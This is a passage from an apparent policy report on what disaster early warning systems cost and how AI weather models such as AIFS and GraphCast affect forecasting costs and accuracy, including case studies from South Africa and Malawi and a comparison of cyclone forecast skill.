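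In 2007 the US government set up a programme to improve hurricane forecasts. Errors in predicted wind speed had been shrinking by 0.4% a year, and afterwards they shrank by 3% a year. Molina and Rudik estimate that the faster progress cut the total cost of hurricanes by 19%, or about $2 billion per storm. The programme spent about $250 million between 2009 and 2019, roughly an eighth of the estimated average saving from a single hurricane.

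This is a surprisingly large effect for better forecasts alone, since whole warning systems were estimated to prevent 8% of the damage in Samoa and 6% in European floods. Some of it may not be due to the forecasts, because storms that strengthen suddenly are hard to predict and may also push more seawater ashore, and the data didn't measure that surge directly. But the results held up after accounting for places exposed to surge. The estimate of $2 billion for each of the 26 hurricanes after 2007, or about $3.5 billion a year, is also far above the value households put on recent improvements in surveys, about $300 million a year.

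Estimates for single sites vary just as widely. Sneh Gulati of Florida International University (FIU) and Buck Sampson, a former navy meteorologist, compared skilled forecasts with unskilled ones at US military bases. According to FIU's *What's an accurate hurricane forecast worth?* (2026), skilled forecasts saved about $200,000 per storm at small bases and more than $70 million at large ones. Their model includes injuries, evacuation costs and the long-term effects of forecast errors.

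These figures don't carry over directly to a poor country. American counties had federal money, paved roads and valuable insured property to help them turn better forecasts into savings. A country with few of these would save less from the same improvement. But its forecasts may be much worse to begin with, and Molina and Rudik's formula gives a higher value to each improvement when $\sigma$ is large.

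### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the shopkeeper has $100 when it is time to act. A family with no savings may know that moving its goods is worth ten times the price and still be unable to pay. The model also assumes a constant price, but a fifth evacuation in one season costs more than the first once the shelters have run out of food.

The cost-loss model treats ten losses of $1,000 as equal to one of $10,000. This is wrong for a household that the larger loss would ruin. Richardson's more general version accounts for this by replacing money with utility, a measure of how much each outcome matters to the household. A household facing ruin should act at a lower probability than its cost-loss ratio suggests, and so accept more false alarms.

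The model has one user, but a weather service has millions. If their cost-loss ratios are above the event frequency, those who don't act on warnings get no benefit, so the value for the whole group is $V$ times the share who act. If a forecast is worth 0.59 to each shopkeeper who acts on it, and 40% of the shopkeepers on a street do, it is worth 0.24 to the street as a whole.

Finally, the basic model assumes that people keep following warnings no matter how many prove false. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) let compliance fall as false alarms increased. In one case, people with a cost-loss ratio of 0.01 did best when forecasters warned only if the chance of the event was at least about 30%.

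## What a national system costs

Hallegatte assumed that a warning system would cost each developing country $10 million a year and that the global forecast would be free. Since then, UN agencies, climate funds and the mobile phone industry have priced several parts of a system separately. Their figures can be used to estimate forecasting's share of the cost.

### What recurs every year

| Item | Mostly a one-off cost | Cost every year |
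|---|---|---|
| Weather stations, river gauges, radar | Instruments, masts, site works | Staff, spare parts, balloons |
| Data links | Servers, satellite terminals | Internet and phone charges |
| Computing | Computers, setting up models | Electricity, specialists, replacements |
| Forecasters | Training | Salaries, offices, retraining |
| Warning channels | Phone alert platform, sirens | Licences, tests |
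| Local preparedness | Plans, shelters | Drills, volunteers' expenses, evacuations |

Maintenance also adds to the yearly cost of every item. A book published by Tudor Rose attributes most of the cost of each surface reading to staff and communications, so even a simple weather station costs more to run than its price suggests. An upper-air station costs more because it measures the atmosphere with balloon-borne instruments that staff rarely recover. If each flight costs $200, two flights a day come to $146,000 a year.

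Some recurring costs are as ordinary as rent and internet access. In December 2023 a fire at a fuel depot in Conakry damaged the dilapidated building of Guinea's weather service, which moved into rented offices. The Climate Risk and Early Warning Systems initiative (CREWS), a fund for the poorest countries and small island states, gave $250,000. According to CREWS's *A decade of mobilising climate finance*, the money paid for the 2024 rent and an internet connection, and helped link 28 weather stations to the international data network.

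Poor internet access limits the usefulness of free forecasts well beyond Guinea. WMO's *Early Warnings for All in Focus* (2025) reports that about 12% of its members' weather services have connections slower than 10 megabits per second, and that a fifth of members still manage their data by hand.

Donor projects last a few years, so they suit one-off costs better than recurring ones. WMO's *New study shows socio-economic benefits of weather observations* attributes many of the gaps in the world's weather data to a lack of long-term funding to run stations. CREWS wants funders to treat maintenance as a core investment.

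### The UN's $3.1 billion plan

The best-known global budget is the Executive Action Plan for 2023–2027, which Guterres presented at the COP27 climate conference in November 2022. In WMO's *Early Warnings for All*, the agencies leading each part estimated the minimum new investment over the five years:

| Part | $ million | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk knowledge | 374 | 12% | Risk data and maps |
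| Observation and forecasting | 1,180 | 38% | Stations, data exchange, regional centres |
| Dissemination | 550 | 18% | Phone alerts, a common message format |
| Preparedness | 1,000 | 32% | Local plans, training, money for early action |
| Total | 3,104 | 100% | |

The agencies reached the estimate by consulting each other, not by adding up national budgets. It covers only new money, not what governments already spend on weather services and civil protection. The $3.1 billion also excludes about $2.1 billion that WMO listed separately for floods, droughts and other water hazards in at least 100 countries.

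The Early Warnings for All plan's budget of $3.1 billion over five years is $620 million a year, or about 8 cents for each of the world's eight billion people. WMO's *Early Warnings for All Action Plan unveiled at COP27* (2022) puts the cost of reaching everyone on Earth at 50 cents per person per year, and the United Nations fact sheet repeats that figure. At 50 cents each, $620 million would cover 1.24 billion people. Covering everyone would cost $4 billion a year, or $20 billion over the five years.

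The figure of 1.24 billion is close to the combined population of the least developed countries and small island states, which are the plan's priority. WMO may have divided the budget by that population and then described those people as everyone. If so, the 50-cent figure excludes India, Pakistan, Nigeria and Indonesia, which have many poor people exposed to floods and storms but are not on the UN's list of least developed countries.

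A real project has a higher cost per person. Baker (2025) reported that the Green Climate Fund, the main UN climate fund for developing countries, had approved most of the money for a five-year, $114.6 million programme in Antigua and Barbuda, Cambodia, Chad, Ecuador, Ethiopia, Fiji and Somalia. Its planners expect it to benefit 26 million people directly, which works out to 88 cents per beneficiary per year. The seven countries have about 200 million people, so the programme would directly benefit roughly one in eight. Reaching the rest might cost less per person, since one forecasting office can serve a whole country. It could also cost more if they live in places that are harder to reach.

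Smaller grants pay for only part of a system. CREWS (2026) was preparing 29 projects worth $124.25 million, an average of $4.3 million each. Its *Pipeline List and Priorities for Project Preparation* (2026) lists an indicative $3 million for Cabo Verde, to help officials turn warnings into action, and $4.5 million for the Central African Republic, to set up flood warnings in selected river basins, mainly around the capital, Bangui.

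### How much money has arrived

Guterres said in November 2026 that the world had mobilised some $2 billion since 2022 and that around 160 countries were receiving support (UN News). The $2 billion is about two-thirds of the plan's $3.1 billion, with a year of the plan left. The share of the work completed may be different, because funders may have spent the money on things or in countries that weren't in the plan.

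*Financing the last mile*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), counted about $480 million in new approvals in 2024 across 328 projects in 127 countries, an average of $1.5 million a project. Half of all national investment was in five countries. Much of the funding from development banks comes as loans, which many of the poorest countries can't take on, and CREWS warns that aid budgets are shrinking.

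Estimates of investment over longer periods differ, which suggests that the $2 billion is approximate too. ITU put global investment at $5.6 billion over ten years, while WMO counted $5.7 billion since 2010, a longer period. CREWS cited a UN figure of $4.04 billion.

Africa alone may need more than the UN's five-year, $3.1 billion plan for the whole world. James Kinyangi of the African Development Bank told Jessop and colleagues that the continent needs an extra $5 billion to $10 billion, or roughly $3 to $7 per African. The bank is working with more than 30 countries, and more than 20 others need money and technical help. Kinyangi's figure isn't directly comparable with the UN's, because the article gives no period for the investment and his figure covers infrastructure, which may include things the UN left out. But even $5 billion is 1.6 times what the UN asked for, which suggests that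 more money will be needed beyond the $3.1 billion.

### The price of phone alerts

Cell broadcast is the easiest part of a system to price because every country needs much the same equipment. The ITU estimates that the core platform costs around $2 million. Countries also have to pay for connecting it to phone networks, licences, training and agreeing on who may send an alert. Once the system is running, each extra message costs almost nothing.

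A draft UN report seen by Jessop and colleagues estimated that extending cell broadcast to every country and maintaining it for three years would cost $500 million. Only 38 countries had a fully working system, and 17 more were close to finishing one. The estimate averages $3.2 million to $3.6 million for each of the 140 to 157 remaining countries, depending on whether those 17 are included. This is consistent with ITU's price for the platform with its extras. The estimate does not specify who would pay from the fourth year.

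Most of the cost is fixed, so small countries pay far more per person. In a country of 50 million people, $3.5 million is 7 cents per person, while in Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people, even the $2 million platform would cost $200 per person. In October 2026 the GSMA, the trade association of mobile phone operators, announced $1.2 million from the US weather and ocean agency, NOAA, for phone alerts in Tuvalu and eight other Pacific island countries. That is about $133,000 per country, far too little to buy each one a platform at ITU's price. The islands would need much cheaper or shared equipment, or other funders. The grant also pays for work with phone companies and disaster agencies on procedures for issuing alerts.

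### What weather stations add, and who pays for them

A forecast starts from measurements of the current atmosphere, and errors at the start grow as the forecast runs further ahead. Satellites supply much of the data, but forecasters still need readings from the ground and from balloons. WMO members have agreed on a minimum set of stations and reports, the Global Basic Observing Network. In the least developed countries and small island states, only 9% of the required surface stations and 13% of the upper-air stations meet the standard, according to the *Annual Programme Narrative Progress Report* (2026) of the Systematic Observations Financing Facility, a UN fund that pays for such stations. Across 39 fragile and conflict-affected countries, just seven surface stations were reporting.

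ECMWF ran experiments to estimate how much data from the missing stations would improve forecasts. The extra data cut forecast errors by over 30% in Africa and by as much as 20% in the Pacific islands. The gains SOFF describes are in forecasts 12 hours ahead. Its steering committee has asked for further experiments on forecasts one to five days ahead, on tropical cyclones and on AI forecasting. Until those are done, it would be a mistake to assume the 30% holds for forecasts two or three days ahead, which is the notice a cyclone evacuation needs.

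SOFF began work in July 2022. The UN MPTF Office, which administers trust funds for UN agencies, describes three phases. First, an experienced weather service from another country helps to work out which stations are missing. Grants then pay for equipment and training. In the last phase, SOFF pays towards stations' running costs, which most projects avoid, but only for stations that share their data to the agreed standard. Under its terms of reference, it covers a global average of 75% of those costs.

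By April 2026, 12 funders had pledged $150 million and SOFF had approved $126 million of investment in 23 countries, about $5.5 million each. WMO's *SOFF in Action* gives the number of countries as 26. More than 100 countries have asked for help, and SOFF says it needs another $150 million by 2027 to support those that are ready. It is also trying to raise $200 million through a bond by the end of 2026, which would bring 30 countries up to the standard, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD).

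The price per station is high. SOFF (2026) budgets $5.76 million over five years for Timor-Leste, which needs to improve one surface station and install one automatic upper-air station. Meteorological Technology International reported that the fund invested $3.5 million in Rwanda to repair three surface stations and install the country's first upper-air station. Projects like these also pay for training and data systems, and installing the equipment can be slow. In Mozambique, surveyors rejected one site because a 15-metre building cast a shadow over it. In the Pacific, builders had to work around unexploded munitions from the Second World War, and in Cabo Verde a flood damaged existing stations.

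These prices cast doubt on the fund's early estimate of its own cost. SOFF's *Systematic Observation Financing Facility. Weather and climate data for resilience* puts the cost at $650 million over ten years and the benefits at $5 billion a year, a return of 77 to one if the benefits began at once. But according to Stein's *Systematic Observations Financing Facility*, closing the gap takes more than 2,000 new or repaired stations, so $650 million allows at most $325,000 for each. At the Rwandan project's cost of $875,000 per station, 2,000 stations would cost $1.75 billion, and the return would be about 29 to one.

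That is still very high, and close to the "over 25" in the study by the World Bank, WMO and Britain's Met Office that estimated the $5 billion. The study did not count lives saved. On the other hand, the $5 billion is about 3% of the $162 billion a year that SOFF gives as the minimum value of weather prediction, including gains to ordinary business as well as disaster losses avoided. If the $162 billion is too high, the $5 billion probably is too.

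The benefits are also spread around the world, since a balloon launched in Chad improves forecasts in other countries. If the global return were 25 to one and the country that runs the station got 2% of it, that country would get back 50 cents for every dollar it spent and would have little financial reason to fund the station. This is the main argument for making richer countries pay for the stations.

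### How much of the bill is forecasting

Hallegatte was right to treat the global forecast as free to poor countries. According to WMO, forecasts everywhere draw on the output of a few World Meteorological Centres. About 76% of its members use shared products from a network of more than 150 specialised centres, which serves countries whether or not they run their own models. The UN plan says that countries have access to global forecasts but need help judging which are reliable and turning them into local warnings.

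What remains is the cost of local and regional forecasting, which the UN plan includes in the $1.18 billion for observation and forecasting without giving it a separate figure. The best available guide is WMO's separate budget for water hazards, which itemises the same part of the system. With 100 countries, the items come to:

| Item | $ million |
|---|---|
| National networks for measuring rivers and other water | 500 |
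| System for reporting the state of rivers, with outlooks | 550 |
| Flood and drought modelling and forecasting | 230 |
| Regional and global forecasting centres, over five years | 26 |
| Water quality monitoring and modelling | 145 |
| Data portal | 1 |
| Total | 1,452 |

The items add up to less than the $1.65 billion total that WMO gives for this part. The two forecasting lines come to $256 million, or 18% of the itemised total and 12% of the $2.1 billion water budget, which also covers warnings and preparedness. If the same 18% applied to the $1.18 billion in the main plan, forecasting would cost about $210 million, or 7% of the $3.1 billion.

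Forecasting's share of the water budget depends on how systems are classified. The second line of the table covers a system that mainly monitors present conditions but also looks weeks or months ahead. Counting a quarter of it as forecasting raises the share from 12% to 19%. A lower estimate is 4%, because WMO allows $2 million per country for flood and drought models and Hallegatte budgeted $50 million per country over five years. That estimate leaves out any local weather model.

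A tenth of the total is a reasonable central estimate for forecast modelling, with a range of about 4% to 20%. The estimate is based on planners' round numbers for investment, mostly in flood systems, and modelling's share of annual running costs could be different. That tenth covers computing and the specialists who fit the models to local rivers, check them against past floods and train colleagues. Most of the specialists' work remains even when a model costs next to nothing to run.

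If forecasting accounts for a tenth of the invented system's cost from the start, making it free would raise the benefit-cost ratio from 3.6 to about 4.0. Under the earlier assumption that forecasting took a quarter of the running budget, the ratio rose to 4.3. Savings could be larger in a middle-income country that runs its own physics-based model on its own supercomputer.

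## How AI weather models work and what they cost to run

AI weather models need almost no computing to produce each new forecast, compared with physics-based models. But they still depend on physics-based models for the records they learn from and the starting point of each forecast, so someone has to keep running those models.

### One forecast, step by step

Since February 2025, ECMWF has run an AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), alongside its physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). Both start from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, called the analysis. Instruments alone can't provide this estimate because there are few of them over the oceans and much of Africa. ECMWF therefore takes its latest short physics-based forecast and adjusts it to fit new readings from satellites, balloons, ships and ground stations. This produces a complete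 map of wind, temperature, humidity and pressure, including in places with no measurements. AIFS can't start a forecast without this help from a physics-based model.

Clare (2026), in *Data-driven weather forecasting*, a lecture at ECMWF, explains what happens next. AIFS represents the globe as about 540,000 points some 31 km apart. For each point it takes in values at the surface and at 14 heights, both now and six hours ago. The first part of the network condenses these onto a coarser grid of about 40,000 points. Sixteen layers then combine each point's values with those from a band of the globe around it, so that after several layers a point over Kenya can reflect conditions far out in the Indian Ocean. The last part turns the result back into weather at the 540,000 points, six hours from now. If $x_t$ is the state of the atmosphere at hour $t$ and $f$ is the network, then

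$$x_{t+6} = f(x_t,\, x_{t-6}).$$

To forecast 12 hours ahead, AIFS runs again on its own output, so $x_{t+12} = f(x_{t+6}, x_t)$. A 15-day forecast takes 60 of these six-hour steps. A physics-based model covers the same 15 days in steps of a few minutes, and IFS calculates the atmosphere at 137 heights in each step.

The network learns the rules inside $f$ from past weather. During training, it repeatedly predicts the weather six hours after a past date, and software slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error. The past weather comes mainly from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of recent decades, which also combines observations with a physics-based model. Because an error in one step feeds into the next, ECMWF then trains AIFS on chains of up to 12 steps, or three days. ECMWF finishes the training on recent analyses, like those AIFS starts from in daily use.

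Training a model to minimise its squared error makes its forecasts too close to the average. Suppose a town has an even chance of calm weather and of winds of 40 metres per second. The single forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 20 metres per second, which won't happen. ECMWF therefore trained a second version, AIFS ENS, with a score that is better when the spread of a set of forecasts matches the real range of outcomes. It produces an ensemble of 51 forecasts. Fifty start from slightly altered versions of the analysis, and random numbers enter the network at each step, so the forecasts diverge and give probabilities.

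### What one run costs

An AIFS forecast takes less than a minute on one graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI, according to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*. Clare gives about three minutes, compared with 30 for the physics-based forecast, but the three minutes probably include more than running the network itself.

Published savings in energy and computing range from about tenfold to a thousandfold. ECMWF (2025) reported an energy saving of about 1,000 times for AIFS ENS. Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS-SUBS*, found a saving of about 200 times for ECMWF's new 46-day AI model. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*, compared computing rather than energy for forecasts at the US agency NOAA. Their single AI forecast needed 0.3% of the computing of the physics-based one, and their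 set of 31 needed 9%. Much of the difference between these figures comes from the grids the models use.

| Forecast | AI model's grid | Physics-based model's grid | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, 51 runs | 31 km | 9 km | About 1,000 times (energy) |
| ECMWF, 46 days | About 100 km | About 36 km | About 200 times (energy) |
| NOAA, single run | 28 km | 13 km | About 330 times (computing) |
| NOAA, 31 runs | 28 km | 28 km | About 11 times (computing) |

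Halving the grid spacing of a physics-based model quadruples the number of grid points and roughly doubles the number of time steps, so the model needs about eight times the computing. By that rule, IFS on a 31 km grid would need about a fortieth of the computing it needs at 9 km. The thousandfold saving would then shrink to about 25-fold, much closer to NOAA's result with matching grids.

Which figure is fairer depends on what the forecast is for. AIFS ENS beats the physics-based ensemble on many measures despite its coarser grid, so the thousandfold saving is a fair figure for forecasts of next week's temperature. The smaller figure is a better guide for forecasts that need the finer grid, such as which side of a ridge the rain will fall on.

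Either way, one AI run uses very little electricity. Colfescu, Bracco and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Aware Earth System Science*, found no published measurement of energy per forecast for any of six leading weather models, so they estimated it from the models' running times and the chips they ran on. Their estimate for a five-day forecast from Google DeepMind's GraphCast was about 0.001 kilowatt-hours, enough to light a 10-watt bulb for about seven minutes, though the true figure could be roughly ten times higher or lower.

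### Training, adjustment and upkeep

Training an AI weather model takes far more energy than running it. Colfescu and colleagues estimated that training took about 2,900 kilowatt-hours for GraphCast and 62,000 for Huawei's Pangu-Weather. With four forecasts a day, training accounts for more than 99% of the energy either model uses in its first year. Even with training included, Rieutord, Mignon and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Energy and carbon footprint considerations for data-driven weather forecasting models* that AI models use 21 to 1,273 times less energy over a year than physics-based models.

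Chips cost more than the electricity to run them. Training GraphCast would have used about $435 of electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Schloer and colleagues used 16 GPUs for about four days for the main stage of training their 46-day model, which would cost about $2,300 at a rent of $1.50 per GPU-hour. That figure leaves out failed experiments and the salaries of the nine specialists who wrote the paper.

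Producing the ERA5 training data took far more computing than training the models. In the units ECMWF uses to charge for computing, Clare puts a physics-based forecast at 180,000, an AI forecast at 0.3 and ERA5 at 15 billion. ERA5 therefore took as much computing as 83,000 physics-based forecasts, or 57 years of them at four a day. A country that adopts an AI model today doesn't need to pay for the data or the training, because ECMWF gives ERA5 away and publishes the trained AIFS. NOAA built its own AI model by training GraphCast further.

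A country may still want to adjust a model to its own weather. It can train the model further on detailed local data, if there are any. A cheaper option is to correct the forecasts statistically. For example, if a town has usually been 2°C warmer than forecast, the correction adds 2°C. In *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026), statistical correction improved both AIFS and IFS forecasts and narrowed the gap between them. The correction requires a record of past measurements, so it works best where there are already weather stations.

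AI models also need upkeep, because the systems that supply their starting point change. In May 2026 ECMWF upgraded IFS, which also changed its analyses. The new analyses were better, but AIFS produced worse forecasts from them because it had learned from the old ones. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes retraining it with five months of trial data from the new system. Even after retraining, errors in Arctic surface temperature were up to 30% larger than before when measured against the new analyses, and tropical temperature forecasts also got somewhat worse. This upgrade changed more than most do, but a small weather service that runs its own copy of AIFS from ECMWF's analyses would face the same problem, and would need someone able to notice it and install the new version.

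WMO's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) similarly says that AI can make forecasts much cheaper to produce and could give advanced tools to weather services that can't run large physics-based models. But it says that building and maintaining the systems still takes a lot of data, computing and expertise, and that countries have unequal access to all three.

### A national service for $1,430 a month

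*Closing Africa's Early Warning Gap* (Ndlovu, 2026) makes the boldest claim about cost, that an AI forecasting system can be 2,000 to 4,545 times cheaper than radar. Ndlovu, of Dimension Research Lab in Cape Town, set up the system after the January 2026 floods in southern Africa and estimates that it costs $1,430 to $1,730 a month to cover all of South Africa. It produces a 15-day forecast every six hours with Atlas, an AI model from the chip maker Nvidia, and answers people's weather questions on WhatsApp in everyday language.

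The price covers one rented GPU at $1,088 a month, five to ten small web servers at $200 to $500 in total, and a database at $100 to $200. These add up to between $1,388 and $1,788 a month, slightly different from the stated range. The price doesn't include staff. Keeping one forecaster on duty around the clock takes about five people. Even at a hypothetical salary of $10,000 each, they would cost $50,000 a year, more than twice the annual bill for the computers.

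The quoted running costs also exclude WhatsApp's message fees, as Ndlovu acknowledges. At half a US cent per message, one alert to the 8.4 million people Ndlovu expects to use the service would cost $42,000. That is more than two years of the quoted running costs, and WhatsApp's owner, Meta, charges a further fee. Cell broadcast avoids these fees and doesn't need a smartphone. WhatsApp could reach about 28 million South Africans, or 47% of the population, and the people it misses include many of the rural poor.

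Ndlovu cites Atlas's good results in global tests but reports no check of the South African forecasts against the weather that followed. The system also has no river model. In an example conversation, the chatbot advises against a trip to Kruger National Park because moisture and air pressure suggest a high risk of flooding. That may be sensible advice for a tourist, but a village needs to know whether its own river will flood.

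The comparison with radar assumes a network of 30, which would cost $60 million to $240 million to build and $150 million to maintain for five years, or $1 million per radar per year. Elsewhere, Ndlovu gives $1 million a year as the cost of maintaining a whole network, which would make the AI system about 630 to 2,900 times cheaper than the radar network.

The larger problem is that radar does a different job. It sends out microwave pulses and uses the echoes from raindrops to show where rain is falling, how heavy it is and which way it is moving. It updates every few minutes with detail down to about a kilometre, so a forecaster can warn a town half an hour before a cloudburst arrives. Ndlovu's forecast gives one value for each 28 km square every six hours, and a thunderstorm can form, flood a valley and die out inside one square between two steps. But radar can't forecast heavy rain three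 days ahead, so a country that wants both kinds of warning needs both tools.

AI may also replace some radars by producing nowcasts from satellite images. WMO describes a project that does this for rain in West Africa, because the region has few radars. The project's cost would be fairer to compare with the cost of radar than the cost of a 15-day forecast is.

### The forecast was already free

Ndlovu's forecast should be compared with other long-range forecasts, which several centres publish for free. The system starts from NOAA's free analysis, which NOAA also uses to produce its own free 16-day physics-based forecast. In December 2025 NOAA launched an AI version as well (insideHPC, *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models*, 2025), with the same 28 km grid and six-hour steps as Ndlovu's forecast. If Ndlovu's system downloaded the AI version, it would not need the GPU, and its monthly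 price would fall to between $300 and $700.

ECMWF opened its full catalogue of current forecasts to everyone on 1 October 2025. According to its *Open Data Roadmap*, users no longer pay for the information and can download much of it for free, though they may pay delivery charges for the rest. Hallegatte's assumption of a free global forecast is therefore even more accurate now than in 2012.

Poor countries still have good reasons to run an AI model themselves, and one is slow internet. A single run of NOAA's AI forecast is about 5.4 gigabytes, according to NSF Unidata, which distributes weather data to universities. At 10 megabits per second, a speed that some weather services don't reach, the download takes 72 minutes. The starting state for Ndlovu's system is about 0.3 gigabytes, which takes four minutes to download at that speed. A weather service that needs data only for its own region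 could download much less in either case.

Another reason to run a model locally is to get more runs, since most centres publish only a few dozen and some users could gain from several hundred. At a minute each, 500 runs would take one GPU a little over eight hours and cost about $12 at the hourly rate Ndlovu paid. A weather service that runs its own model can also choose a finer grid over its own territory, as Malawi has tried.

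### Malawi and Norway

Malawi's weather service and the Norwegian Meteorological Institute (MET Norway) have worked together since 2019. In 2025 they set out to run an AI model in Malawi with a $250,000 grant, and CREWS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Early Warnings for All (EW4All)* (2025) gives the budget:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Norwegian staff, 1,751 hours | $126,000 |
| Malawian staff | $15,000 |
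| Travel, training and workshops | $58,500 |
| Computers and software | $18,000 |
| WMO's administrative fee | $32,500 |

Staff accounted for 56% of the total, and computers and software for 7%. The 1,751 hours, about a year of full-time work for one person, were spent on a model that already existed.

That model is Bris, which MET Norway built from AIFS. MET Norway trained Bris on 43 years of ERA5, then on three and a half years of more detailed Nordic data, so its grid is fine over one region and coarse elsewhere. For Malawi, the team moved the fine part of the grid to southern Africa but has not yet trained the model on local data. The detail Bris adds over Malawian hills is therefore based on patterns learned over Nordic hills. ECMWF's Forecast-in-a-Box software prepares the starting state, runs Bris and draws the maps.

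*Bris and Forecast-in-a-Box*, by Østvand, Futsæter and colleagues, reports that a 10-day forecast took two minutes on part of a GPU in Norway's cloud, and 8 and 19 minutes on two desktop machines. When Cyclone Jude reached Malawi in March 2025, a power shortage stopped the weather service from running its physics-based regional model. In such a shortage, staff could run an AI model on a desktop machine powered by a small generator, or colleagues in Oslo could run it for them.

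Bris has been running at Malawi's weather service since February 2026, alongside the older models. Its forecasts of ordinary weather look promising, but the team says it needs to improve on extremes. The forecasters' priorities are better upkeep of instruments and data, and tools that turn a forecast into its likely effects on people. SOFF is spending 15 times the AI pilot's budget on weather stations in Malawi. The $3.8 million pays for repairs to four surface stations and for the country's first upper-air station in 15 years, according to WMO's *Key Takeaways from the Learning Session* (2026).

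Cheap forecasts can also lead to conflicting warnings. In *AI for EW4All in Malawi*, Mtilatila and Skålin call AI forecasts cheap and quick to produce, but want rules to limit the number of competing sources of warnings. They head the Malawian and Norwegian weather services, so they have an interest in being the only official source of warnings. Still, if anyone with a rented GPU can send out flood alerts, people will sometimes get two that disagree. WMO also wants national services to remain the authority on public warnings.

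### Training for thirty governments

A broader programme by the University of Chicago and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence brought weather service and agriculture ministry staff from Bangladesh, Chile, Ethiopia, Kenya and Nigeria to the United Arab Emirates for five days in September 2025. They learned to run AI models, test them and adapt them to local needs, and each went home with a laptop containing several GPUs. The organisers plan to add 25 more countries, and HCWF, the Chicago initiative behind the training, has since begun work with Ethiopia's government.

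Five days of training is little compared with the year of Norwegian staff time that went into Malawi's pilot. The courses may be enough for a weather service that already has programmers and good local records, but other services will probably need a long-term partner. The programme is aimed mainly at farmers, who can use a forecast of when the rains will start to decide what to plant and when. They can often act on it without a shelter, a siren or an evacuation order.

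## How well AI models forecast the hazards that kill

A cheap forecast helps a warning system only if it is accurate for dangerous weather. AI models now forecast cyclone tracks and extreme heat better than the best physics-based models, and an AI system for river floods outperforms the older global system. Whether AI also forecasts cyclone strength better depends on the model. There is little evidence on how well AI models forecast extreme rain. Some of the deadliest disasters, such as earthquakes, don't start in the atmosphere, so weather models can't forecast them.

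### Where a cyclone will go

Every year the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) compares its forecasts with what the storms did. In 2025 its forecasters used AI models in daily work for the first time. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecast Verification Report* that Google DeepMind's model was slightly more accurate than the official forecast in the Atlantic from 12 hours to three days ahead. In the eastern Pacific it was more accurate from two to five days ahead.

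The official forecast is hard to beat because human forecasters combine many models. Its average Atlantic error in 2025 was 37 km at 12 hours and 300 km at five days. ECMWF's physics-based model ranked in the middle of the field for the first three days but did well on days four and five.

DeepMind's lead grew in 2026. By 6 September, its track forecasts five days ahead were up to 30% more accurate than the official ones, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). That figure covers the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific combined. The Pacific probably had most of the storms, since NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts only one Atlantic hurricane all year.

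That hurricane, Isaias, hit Florida in October. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes an analysis by the company HurriLab. The European and American physics-based ensembles forecast landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. The AI ensembles from ECMWF and NOAA did worse than DeepMind's model but much better than the physics-based ensembles.

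Much of this evidence comes from people who co-wrote DeepMind's paper on its cyclone model: Cangialosi, Martinez, HurriLab's founder, and James Franklin, who compiled the 2026 figures. Measuring the distance between a storm's forecast and actual positions leaves little room for bias, but a check by outsiders is still useful.

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026), a study from the French research institute INRIA and the insurer AXA, scored ensemble forecasts of cyclones in every ocean by how much probability they gave to the place where each storm went. DeepMind's newer model scored better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, and DeepMind's older model, GenCast, did so on 78%. On 106 storms from 2021 to 2023, GenCast scored better than the ECMWF ensemble on 68%, and Nvidia's FourCastNet 3 did so on 58%.

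The score counts only the runs in which the storm appeared. In 2025 the newer DeepMind model missed the storm in 21% of its runs, compared with 34% for ECMWF's, so the AI model did better on this measure too. The test included only cyclones that formed, so it can't measure how often a model predicts one that never forms. Those false alarms matter a great deal to a country deciding whether to evacuate.

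Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports a gain in lead time of about one day. On storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were as accurate as other models' two-day forecasts. An extra day is more than the 18 hours volunteers needed to reach the last villages in the invented cyclone at the start of this report. DeepMind has also released the model for anyone to run.

AI forecasts can change a lot from one run to the next, which makes them harder to act on. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest errors overall, but its predicted track swung back and forth at first, while the official forecast moved steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. Officials can't order an evacuation and cancel it six hours later, so a weather service that uses such a model still needs a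 forecaster to judge whether a shift in the predicted track is real.

### How strong it will be

ECMWF's free AIFS is the model that a poor country is most likely to run. In 2025 it forecast hurricane tracks better than ECMWF's physics-based model but showed no skill in forecasting their strength, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026).

Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS-TC*, measured AIFS's errors in forecasting peak wind for 70 storms from 2025, at lead times from 12 hours to seven days. The average error was 14.9 metres per second, nearly all of it from forecasting winds that were too weak. Typhoon Ragasa reached Category 5 (winds above 70 metres per second), but AIFS never forecast anything stronger than a tropical storm (winds below 33 metres per second).

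AIFS makes this error because a 31 km grid is too coarse for the small ring of violent wind at a cyclone's centre. Its training also pushes its forecasts towards the average. Since the error is consistent, software can correct much of it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, an AI model working as a coding agent under one scientist's direction, built a correction in a few hours. The correction was trained on nine years of past AIFS forecasts and uses the forecast weather around the storm and the storm's current strength.

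These are the average errors in peak wind for 2025, in metres per second. "Rapid strengthening" means a rise of at least 15 metres per second within a day.

| Forecast | All oceans | Atlantic and eastern Pacific | Rapid strengthening |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS, uncorrected | 14.9 | 18.2 | 36.6 |
| AIFS, corrected | 5.6 | 5.7 | 10.8 |
| DeepMind's cyclone model | 5.2 | 5.5 | 12.2 |
| NHC's official forecast | None issued | 5.5 | 10.3 |

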